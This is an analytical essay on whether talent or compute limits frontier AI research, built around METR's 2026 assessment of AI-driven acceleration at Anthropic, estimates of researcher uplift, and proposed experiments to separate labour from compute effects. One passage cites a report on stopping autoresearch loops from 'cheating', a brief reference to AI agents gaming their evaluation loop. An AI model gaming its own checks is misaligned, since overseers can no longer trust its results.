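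Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three sources of American help for Chinese laboratories: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American laboratories moved to block all three. This may provide a cleaner test of how much computing power matters, but if Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is the loss of chips or the loss of model outputs.

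### Following is cheaper than leading

Even if followers copied the leaders perfectly, we would learn little about what limits the leaders. Suppose that 5 per cent of ideas work. A laboratory at the frontier then has to test 20 ideas, on average, to find a good one. A follower that learns which idea worked can test only that one, so it keeps up with a twentieth of the experiment compute. This would be true even if compute were the only thing that limited research at the frontier. A follower's low compute use can therefore reflect how much compute the leader used on ideas that failed.

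One way to tell the two regimes apart is to look at who makes the discoveries. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important ones came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute. These include modern language models based on the Transformer, the laws that relate a model's performance to its size, and reasoning models. This fits a compute-dominated regime, but rich companies also attract inventive people, and their inventions did not necessarily need many chips. The Transformer, for example, already showed its advantage in small models.

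Lin Junyang, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, offered an explanation in a discussion that Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* summarises. He said that Chinese companies use most of their compute to deliver current projects, whereas OpenAI has chips to spare for exploring future designs. He added that scarcity pushes Chinese teams to optimise their methods and systems in ways they otherwise would not. MLA and GRPO are inventions of that kind, which reduce the computing resources a known type of model needs. A team can check such a saving without first building a model larger than any that exists.

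On this account, a shortage of chips affects both how many discoveries a laboratory makes and which ones. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. DeepSeek's work on continual learning could be an exception. Liang says nobody has yet found a method that works, so there is nothing to copy. If DeepSeek solves the problem first, with a few per cent of its rivals' chips, that would be much stronger evidence than any benchmark score that AI research is limited by talent.

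### Companies with chips to spare

Owning the most chips has not been enough to produce the best models. Amazon is one of the largest buyers of AI chips. Its Ergo model, released on 1 December 2026, was the best American open-weight model, but Raschka found that it was 175 days behind the frontier. That was nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been at its release. SpaceX owns the Colossus 2 data center, yet Anthropic had the leading model in December. Epoch AI also thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, were probably inefficient for their size.

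A company may use only some of its chips for research. Amazon, for example, rents most of its chips to customers. A company that enters the field late may also need time to catch up, whatever its resources. These cases show that compute is not sufficient, but they don't show that one per cent more staff would have helped more than one per cent more chips.

Meta fell behind DeepSeek despite having more chips, and it tried to catch up by hiring. SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2, from 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier, and Raschka puts Llama 3.1, from July 2024, only 71 days behind. The next generation, Llama 4, went badly, and Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning its largest model, Behemoth, in favour of a closed one. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from its rivals at very high pay and formed Meta Superintelligence Labs.

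If Meta had lacked only talent, the new staff should have returned it to the lead. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought it was too early to judge. By December, more than a year after the hiring began, Anthropic led the proprietary models on Raschka's index and Amazon led the American open-weight ones, so Meta was first in neither group. Meta had kept buying chips throughout, so even a full recovery would not have shown whether talent or computing power was responsible. A failure to recover is easier to interpret, because it suggests that a laboratory can have famous researchers and plenty of chips and still lack something else, such as an organisation that lets the researchers work together or the results of several years of its rivals' experiments.

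## What happened when AI took over much of the research labour

In 2026, AI systems did a large part of the daily work at some frontier laboratories, especially the coding, which added more labour than any laboratory could have hired in a year. A laboratory short of labour should have sped up a great deal, while one short of compute should have put most of the new labour into experiments that then waited for chips. The change is the best natural experiment so far for telling the two regimes apart, because it involved real work, unlike the hypothetical questions researchers answered in interviews, and took place at the frontier, where there was no leader to copy.

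Interpreting the result takes three quantities. P is how many times faster methods improve than before. U is the uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output. The third, k, is how many times more experiment compute the laboratory has than it would have had if its supply had kept growing at the old rate. With the Cobb–Douglas function,

P = U^ε_L × k^ε_K,

where ε_L and ε_K are the output elasticities of labour and compute. The equation leaves out ordinary growth in staff and chips, which in earlier years roughly made up for ideas getting harder to find.

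If experiment compute stays on its old path (k = 1) and an uplift of 4 makes methods improve twice as fast, labour's elasticity must be 0.5, because the square root of 4 is 2. In late 2026, outsiders had a rough figure for P, conflicting figures for U and no direct measurement of k.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also had scores for unreleased models but did not test them itself.

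METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most but not all of the team shared this judgement. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

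The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. METR found that the company's best models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration still under way in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that this might change.

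Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. When it introduced its model Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the effect of AI was "well short" of doubling its overall progress. In August, it said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the August report was a factor just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

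The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy requires it to declare "dramatic acceleration" if progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed their early warning threshold in July. Anthropic wrote in the document for its planned share sale that it might meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration imminently.

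### How firm the doubling is

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is about how difficulty is distributed among the benchmarks' tasks, which determines how much better a model must be to gain a point near the top of the scale. When METR varied such assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

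When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, so even a recovery would look like acceleration.

Sceptics had raised another objection in the spring. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's old trend of about 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend. The sceptics argued that if AI had sped up all of Anthropic's research, both models should have benefited. They suspected that Mythos was ahead because it was a much larger model, in which case the jump came from training compute and later models might return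 to the old pace.

The unreleased models that METR learned about weaken this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no lasting change. With the internal models added, progress stays fast after the jump, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also saw how much compute Anthropic had used for training, which the critics had to guess.

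Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it cut confidential details that might help competitors speed up. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so the public has neither METR's figure for P nor its analysis of what limits research. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

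Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions in a public post and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The company's incentives are not clearly one-sided. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down while METR was at work. A finding of rapid acceleration supports that call and also helps the company's share price.

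### Ideas, code and compute

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they tried far more ideas once AI was writing the code. Programming time had been a limit in that researcher's work, and the extra labour from AI removed it.

*Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget*, an AI-written summary of a critique of METR's report on the site Barlark (2026), gives two remarks from METR's interviews. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute. These remarks match Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that a team with instant coding would gain much more from extra chips than a team that wrote its own code. But the second researcher also named ideas as a bottleneck, and coming up with ideas is research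 labour that depends on taste, so a laboratory can have more code than it needs and still be short of talent.

Hiring also contributed to the speed-up. One employee called it probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. In telling the two regimes apart, it matters little whether the extra labour came from new hires or from software, as long as the estimate of U includes both. An estimate that counts only AI would overstate the effect of labour.

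*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Barlark's summary applies this to experiment compute in particular. Compute could still limit research, because a company that expects to buy several times more chips next year can foresee no shortage even if it needs every one of them. METR's reasoning on this point is redacted.

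### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If overall progress doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, and Cotra (2026) worked out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation uses effective compute, which grows through both bigger training runs and better methods. AI research speeds up only the methods, so if total growth doubles while training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, all of the extra growth must come from methods. Redwood Research guesses that, across the whole field, training compute multiplies effective compute by 3.5 a year and methods multiply it by 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, methods then supply about 55 per cent of the growth, so they would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast for total growth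 to double. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, or 2 to 3 after allowing for doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

The second step estimates the labour uplift from the pace of progress in methods. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so labour's elasticity is 0.5. Doubling the pace then takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so the uplift must be between 4 and 9.

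The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows only at its old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months it would have to be about 10, although a much higher or lower figure is also plausible. An uplift of 10 means that researchers work as if in a "time warp bubble" where they think, read, write and talk ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less because they would have to coordinate.

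The third step is the least certain. Suppose the faster pace has so far given Anthropic one more doubling of efficiency than it would otherwise have achieved. If r, the return to research effort, is 1.5, which is within the range of published estimates, restoring the pace takes about 59 per cent more research effort. That requires 2.5 times the labour if labour's elasticity is 0.5. The range of 4 to 9 then becomes roughly 10 to 23, and a second extra doubling would raise it again. Cotra's 10 is therefore a cautious figure if the standard equation for ideas getting harder to find is right.

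Using this result as evidence about the regime would be circular, because Cotra assumed an elasticity of 0.5, which gives labour and compute equal weight, and derived the tenfold uplift from it. With P at 2.5, the second step gives an uplift of about 6 at that elasticity, but 21 if labour's elasticity is 0.3 and 3.7 if it is 0.7. A compute-dominated laboratory with much faster researchers would therefore make the same progress as a talent-dominated one with moderately faster researchers.

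Cotra used the calculation to forecast how soon AI might overtake people, not to measure an elasticity. As a check, the post gives Anthropic staff's own estimate of their uplift, about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to 10. If that estimate is reliable, it supports both the uplift and the elasticity of 0.5, because nobody derived it from an assumption about compute.

### What the staff think AI does for them

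The figure of 12 comes from informal polls held in October on Slack, the company's messaging system. Employees voted with emoji reactions on how much the most capable internal model sped up their work. METR treated the average as very loose evidence.

An earlier survey, in March, had given a median uplift of 4. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains what a true uplift of 4 would mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and having technical staff who got no AI help but did four hours of work every hour without tiring. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely.

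The survey also fits poorly with Anthropic's account of its overall progress at the time. Greenblatt has proposed that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, a fourfold uplift in labour makes research 2.1 times as fast without extra compute, but in April the company described the effect of AI as well short of a doubling. Either the staff overestimated their uplift, or labour's elasticity is lower than 0.55.

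There are good reasons to doubt the estimates by Anthropic's staff of how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about what its models could do and found that it provided little evidence, because it had few participants, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, so their errors may be smaller. But people evidently find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

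People asked about their own work may also think mainly of the tasks that AI speeds up. For example, a researcher who writes code 30 times faster but takes just as long to decide what to test could sincerely vote for 12.

### Kwa's inference from eightfold code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much AI had raised researchers' productivity at Anthropic from the amount of code merged there. In the second quarter of 2026, each active contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so researchers did not become eight times as productive. Kwa therefore treated coding and everything else a researcher does as two inputs to that person's output.

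The simplest version assumes a Cobb–Douglas function and that researchers used to spend half their time on code. If AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is

U = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

The elasticity in this calculation describes how coding combines with other work. The calculation does not depend on how labour combines with experiment compute, so it avoids the circularity in Cotra's argument.

Nobody knows how well code can replace the rest of a researcher's work, so Kwa repeated the calculation for a wide range of possibilities, and the uplift hardly changed. If coding and other work are strong complements (σ = 0.5), extra code is of little use, so researchers shift their time to other work. AI must then make coding about 23 times faster to account for the eightfold rise in code, which frees a lot of time for other work. The uplift is 2.75. If the two are good substitutes (σ = 2), researchers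 spend most of their time on code, so a speed-up of less than five times accounts for the same rise. The uplift is 2.91.

These results are so close partly by luck. σ has almost no effect on the uplift when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is near the 8-fold rise here.

Code quality is a greater source of doubt. AI systems tend to write more lines for the same function. In METR's experiment of early 2025, developers with AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for both effects lowers Kwa's estimate to about 1.8 to 2.1.

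Researchers also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Some of the new code goes into products and doesn't help research. One of Kwa's colleagues thought that corrections like these could reduce the real increase to about 2.5-fold and the uplift to 1.6. But if AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the simplest estimate of the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and noted that others at METR disagreed.

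METR has also tried a more direct method, in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

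The 1.8-fold gain is from one model to the next, so estimating the gain over working without AI requires the earlier model's uplift, which Kwa's method can roughly supply. In the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.6 or its predecessor, they merged about 2.5 times as much code as in the early years. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, and multiplying it by 1.8 gives an uplift of 2.8. This is close to Kwa's 2.83, but the agreement is weak evidence because one well-defined task cannot represent all of research. Still, it adds to the case that the true uplift in mid-2026 was nearer 3 than 12.

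### What the estimates imply about the regime

With an independent figure for the uplift, we can run Cotra's calculation backwards to find labour's elasticity, which is ln P / ln U if experiment compute stayed on its old path. If AI's share of the acceleration was 80 per cent of a doubling, AI made methods improve about 2.5 times as fast. The table also includes Cotra's lower and upper values.

| Estimate of the uplift | Elasticity if P = 2 | Elasticity if P = 2.5 | Elasticity if P = 3 |
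|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (Slack polls, October) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 4 (staff survey, March) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simplest version) | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.06 |

If the elasticities of labour and compute add up to 1, compute dominates when labour's elasticity is below 0.5, and talent dominates when it is above 0.5. Anthropic was therefore in the compute-dominated regime if the Slack polls are right, but in the talent-dominated one if Kwa is. A large acceleration from a modest uplift implies that labour has a strong effect on progress, so doubts about the size of AI's uplift strengthen the case for talent.

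Three problems weaken the evidence in the top row. The first is that METR measured the pace over a whole year, but the Slack polls recorded the uplift at the end of it. By Kwa's figures for code, the uplift rose from about 1.6 in late 2025 to 2.4 in early 2026 and 2.8 in the spring. The year's progress therefore came from an average uplift well below the final one, which raises the estimated elasticity.

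The estimate of labour's elasticity also rises if ideas get harder to find. With r at 1.5 and one extra doubling of efficiency, research effort must have grown about fourfold to make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. If a twelvefold increase in labour produced that fourfold increase in effort, the elasticity is 0.56 instead of 0.37, which is just above the threshold. This assumes that faster researchers do not duplicate one another's work.

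The table also assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the uplift grows, which would be wrong if labour and compute are complements. A laboratory that started with equal elasticities for the two inputs and a σ of 0.71 would speed up about 2.6-fold with an uplift of 12. The polls are therefore consistent with a laboratory in which neither input dominated a year earlier. Its elasticity of labour would by now have fallen to about 0.27, and compute would dominate.

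The elasticity of 0.88 in the bottom row leaves almost no role for compute, which is hard to reconcile with the company spending many times more on compute than on staff. Correcting for long-winded code lowers the uplift to about 2 and raises the elasticity at P = 2.5 to 1.3. A one per cent rise in labour would then speed up research by more than one per cent, which almost nobody believes.

A lower figure for the acceleration would remove the problem. If the true figure is 1.4, as in METR's comparison of all developers, methods improved only about 1.7 times as fast, and Kwa's uplift of 2.83 implies an elasticity of 0.53. Alternatively, something besides labour may have contributed.

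### If compute rose with labour

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the missing contribution was experiment compute. When a company's researchers become more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but faster growth in experiment compute remains a possible cause.

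Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by K, and the company multiplies its research compute by K as well, then

P = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

Labour accounts for 55 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and compute accounts for 45 per cent. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. This reduces AI's share to 44 per cent (0.55 × 80) and assigns 36 per cent to compute. The remaining 20 per cent is still attributed to METR's other factors.

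In Tadepalli's account, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make research 2.5 times as fast, so Cotra's squaring step doesn't apply. The uplift needed then happens to equal Kwa's central estimate, which removes the conflict between a doubled pace and a modest uplift.

It depends on how easily Anthropic could get the extra compute. If the price of compute stayed constant, the formula implies that a company spending its money most effectively would raise research compute in exact proportion to the uplift. But extra chips usually cost more, whether the company buys them at short notice or diverts them from customers. The table shows how AI's share changes if the cost of an additional unit of compute rises each time the company doubles its research compute.

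| Rise in the cost of the last unit per doubling | Research compute if the uplift is 2 | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | × 1.4 | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5-fold | × 1.2 | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | × 1.2 | 85% | 68% |
| No extra compute at any price | × 1 | 100% | 80% |

By Tadepalli's numbers, as Barlark reports them, AI's share reaches 80 per cent only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, as in the third case. But this is 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI and compute together. If a fifth of the total acceleration had other causes, AI's share of the total would be 64 per cent. AI alone could account for METR's full 80 per cent only if research compute did not respond to the uplift at all.

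Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips between teams. AI's share of the joint effect could reach 80 per cent for this reason only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, since laboratories reconsider how they divide their compute all the time.

Labour's elasticity could be higher than 0.55, and at 0.9 AI's share would rise to 72 per cent. Tadepalli considers an elasticity that high implausible because laboratories spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests a figure below 0.55. But these budgets are weak evidence, because a shortage of good people holds down spending on staff. Even at 0.7, though, AI's share would be only 56 per cent.

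METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by AI's share. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then none of the effect would have happened without AI, and in that sense AI caused all of it. According to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli also reads METR this way. On that reading, the two figures would be compatible. But only Tadepalli's split is useful for working out elasticities, because it separates the effect of each input from the company's reason for increasing it.

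Anthropic's spending does not clearly show the extra compute that the argument depends on. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier, which is about the usual growth rate. Similar growth in earlier years accompanied steady progress. Research compute could have grown faster than before only if its share of the total rose or Anthropic moved chips from final training runs to experiments.

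Either is possible. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and development in the first half of 2026, but it has not published how this share changed or how much went to experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities work. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic ended that check before METR reached a conclusion.

Better models also affect the supply of chips through sales. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and points out that more revenue means more money for compute. But more sales also mean more customers competing with researchers for the same chips. It is therefore hard to predict from better models alone whether research compute grew faster or slower than before.

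If Tadepalli is right that both inputs rose by the same factor, the natural experiment cannot show whether talent or computing power limits research. Multiplying labour and compute by 2.5 makes research 2.5 times as fast whether labour's elasticity is 0.3, 0.55 or 0.7, as long as the elasticities of labour and compute add up to 1. Anthropic's progress would therefore have looked the same under Tadepalli's assumed labour elasticity of 0.55 as under Cotra's assumed 0.5.

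## Experiments that could tell the regimes apart

An experiment could separate the effects of labour and compute by changing one while holding the other fixed. Its designers would have to write down what they expect under each regime before they see the result.

Several economists have proposed trials of this kind. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ, which they could not determine from data on past spending. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise each team's labour as well.

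### A two-by-two trial

An experiment could divide similar teams into four groups. One carries on as before, one gets four times the labour, one gets four times the experiment compute, and one gets four times as much of both. The table shows how fast each group would progress under the CES function, as a multiple of the unchanged group's rate. For example, with equal weights and σ = 2, extra labour alone gives (0.5 + 0.5 × √4)² = 2.25.

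| Weight of compute and σ | Labour × 4 | Compute × 4 | Both × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, σ = 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 0.5, σ = 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.5, σ = 0.71 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 0.8, σ = 1 (compute-dominated) | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.2, σ = 1 (talent-dominated) | 3.0 | 1.3 | 4 |

With equal weights, extra labour alone speeds up progress between 1.8 and 2.25 times, depending on σ, so the trial would be a poor way to estimate σ but a much better way to identify the regime. With a compute weight of 0.8, extra compute helps more than twice as much as extra labour. This remains true if σ is 2 (3.2 times against 1.4) or 0.71 (2.8 against 1.25).

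The number of teams needed depends on how much teams differ by chance. Suppose equally equipped teams typically differ by a factor of about 1.5 in what they achieve. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), four or five teams per group would be enough to distinguish a gain of 3.0 from a gain of 1.3. If the weight of compute were only 0.6, the gains would be 2.3 and 1.7, and each group would need about 33 teams.

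The teams that get more of both inputs help to measure σ. If the product of the gains from labour alone and compute alone is larger than the gain from both together, the inputs are substitutes, and if it is smaller, they are complements. With equal weights, the product is 5.1 at σ = 2 and 3.3 at σ = 0.71, compared with 4 for both together. Telling those two values of σ apart would take about 28 teams per group.

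Larger changes in the ratio of labour to compute reveal σ more clearly, and a laboratory can make them cheaply by taking compute away. A team with a hundredth of its usual chips has the same ratio as a team with 100 times its usual staff. With equal weights, it would work at 30 per cent of its usual pace if σ = 2, 10 per cent if σ = 1 and 4 per cent if σ = 0.71. A compute weight of 0.7 with σ = 1 would also give 4 per cent, so the laboratory would still need the other groups to measure the weights. The team might also switch to problems that need few chips, which would make compute look easier to replace than it is.

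Quadrupling a team's human staff is slow and expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead or, cheaper still, asking managers how much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Answers of 1.2, 1.6 and 2 times their current progress would imply elasticities of about 0.26 for labour and 0.68 for compute. These answers would be guesses, but they would at least compare the two inputs for the same team.

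### Compute quotas and new clusters

Laboratories could randomize part of how they divide their chips among teams. For three months, a randomly chosen half of the teams might get 1.6 times their normal quota while the rest got 0.4 times, and then the two halves would swap. The laboratory's total compute would stay the same, but the better-supplied teams would have four times as much as the others. They should make about 3 times as much progress as the others if compute has a weight of 0.8, and about 1.3 times as much if it has a weight of 0.2.

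A team can waste much of the compute its quota allows. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research tasks on a simulated chip that replays recorded runs. The agents spent 52 per cent of their chip time on work needed for the answer and 22 per cent on unnecessary work, and left the chip idle for the other 26 per cent. Telling them to keep every chip busy did not help, but a purpose-built program for managing the agents removed most of the delay. If teams waste extra chips in this way, a quota trial will give a lower elasticity for compute than a better-organised laboratory would have.

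The opening of a new cluster can serve as a natural experiment, especially if construction delays rather than researchers' needs set the date. Doubling experiment compute should speed up research about 1.7-fold if the compute weight is 0.8, and 1.15-fold if it is 0.2. The first few weeks would be misleading, because researchers would start with the best ideas in their backlog. Managers may also time a round of hiring or a final training run to coincide with the opening.

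SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on many chips, has tried something similar on a tiny scale. It gave one AI agent 16 chips and had it repeat Karpathy's exercise of improving a small training program through five-minute tests. The agent reached its best result in about 8 hours, compared with about 72 in a simulation with one chip. Sixteen times the compute made research nine times as fast, which implies an elasticity of ln 9 / ln 16, or about 0.79. That is plausible for an agent that can write a new test faster than one chip can run it, but the estimate rests on a single comparison by a company with a commercial interest in the result.

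### Agents with different amounts of time and compute

AI agents make controlled trials cheaper, because an experimenter can run identical copies with different resources. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) held compute fixed and varied only the researcher. In each of eight tasks, a person or a model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always wrote and ran the experiments. Each researcher had one H100 chip and up to 40 hours of computing.

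The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, performed as if it had 2.3 times as much compute as the best human expert on each task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Better judgement can therefore replace some compute, at least in small experiments that run one after another. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this saves time on the same hardware rather than reducing the number of chips.

More thinking by the same model had a less certain effect. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it used its compute 1.38 times as efficiently. The interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. Better researchers also seem to get more from extra compute. Only 21 per cent of runs by GPT-5, an older model, improved their result after the first 30 hours, compared with 43 per cent of runs by Fable 5.1. A trial with a weak agent could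 therefore wrongly suggest that extra compute doesn't help.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of chips in 30 data-science competitions, but each chip came with its own agent, so labour and compute rose together. After 24 hours, one agent ranked above about 57 per cent of entrants on average, four agents above 71 per cent and eight above 72 per cent. The small gain from four to eight could mean that good ideas had run out, or only that places near the top of a leaderboard are harder to win. When eight agents each started from scratch instead of sharing results, they soon stopped improving, at about the level a single agent reached later.

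A full two-by-two trial with agents would be affordable. A TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average, including at most $100 for the chip. With eight tasks and six runs per task in each of the four groups, the trial would cost roughly $135,000, assuming that quadrupling an input quadruples its part of the cost.

However, extra working time for an agent may be a poor substitute for extra human labour. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents' gains usually levelled off after about nine hours, and that agents then used more of their resources on retries and near-repeats of old experiments. It links the levelling off to agents losing track of their work as their records grew. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argues that agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all, so the returns to spending on them fall quickly. In either case, a trial could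 suggest that labour hardly matters even though another human researcher would have helped a great deal.

Records of how agents spend their time suggest that compute is the limit. In a four-day project described in *Athanor* (2026), agents spent 87 per cent of their session time waiting for jobs and 3.6 per cent reasoning. Chips accounted for about $10,800 of the $11,800 cost. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project in which queueing and training took about 90 per cent of the time. An infinitely fast agent running the same experiments would have saved only one week. But it might have used its speed to plan fewer and better experiments, and the project's log does not separate waiting for a free chip from waiting for a run to finish.

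### Testing the ideas that researchers skipped

Some laboratories and companies already record how often proposed changes work. Belio (2026), at the software company Red Hat, let an agent run Karpathy's exercise for 24 hours, and the agent kept 29 of its 198 changes. Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* reports a similar test in which GPT-5.4 had 67 per cent of its proposals accepted, compared with 17 per cent for Spark, a faster model. Spark made nearly twice as many proposals but had about half as many accepted. Each rejected proposal used five minutes of chip time, so better judgement saved compute.

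Testing a random sample of the ideas that researchers had decided to skip would be more informative than measuring a success rate alone. A success rate does not identify the regime, because an agent can score highly by proposing only safe, trivial changes. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 of its 40 ideas a month and 10 per cent of them work. If 8 per cent of the skipped ideas would also work, doubling the compute would raise monthly successes from 2 to 3.6. If only 1 per cent would work, successes would rise only to 2.2, and the laboratory would gain more from better ideas.

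Researchers could also record a prediction before each experiment. The more accurately they can predict results, the more experiments they can skip, and the more easily labour can replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

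### Checking small runs against large ones

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A laboratory could rank 20 methods in small runs, publish or seal the ranking, and then train larger models with each method. If the ranking held in runs 1,000 times larger, that would point towards a talent-dominated regime. If it often changed, that would point towards a compute-dominated one.

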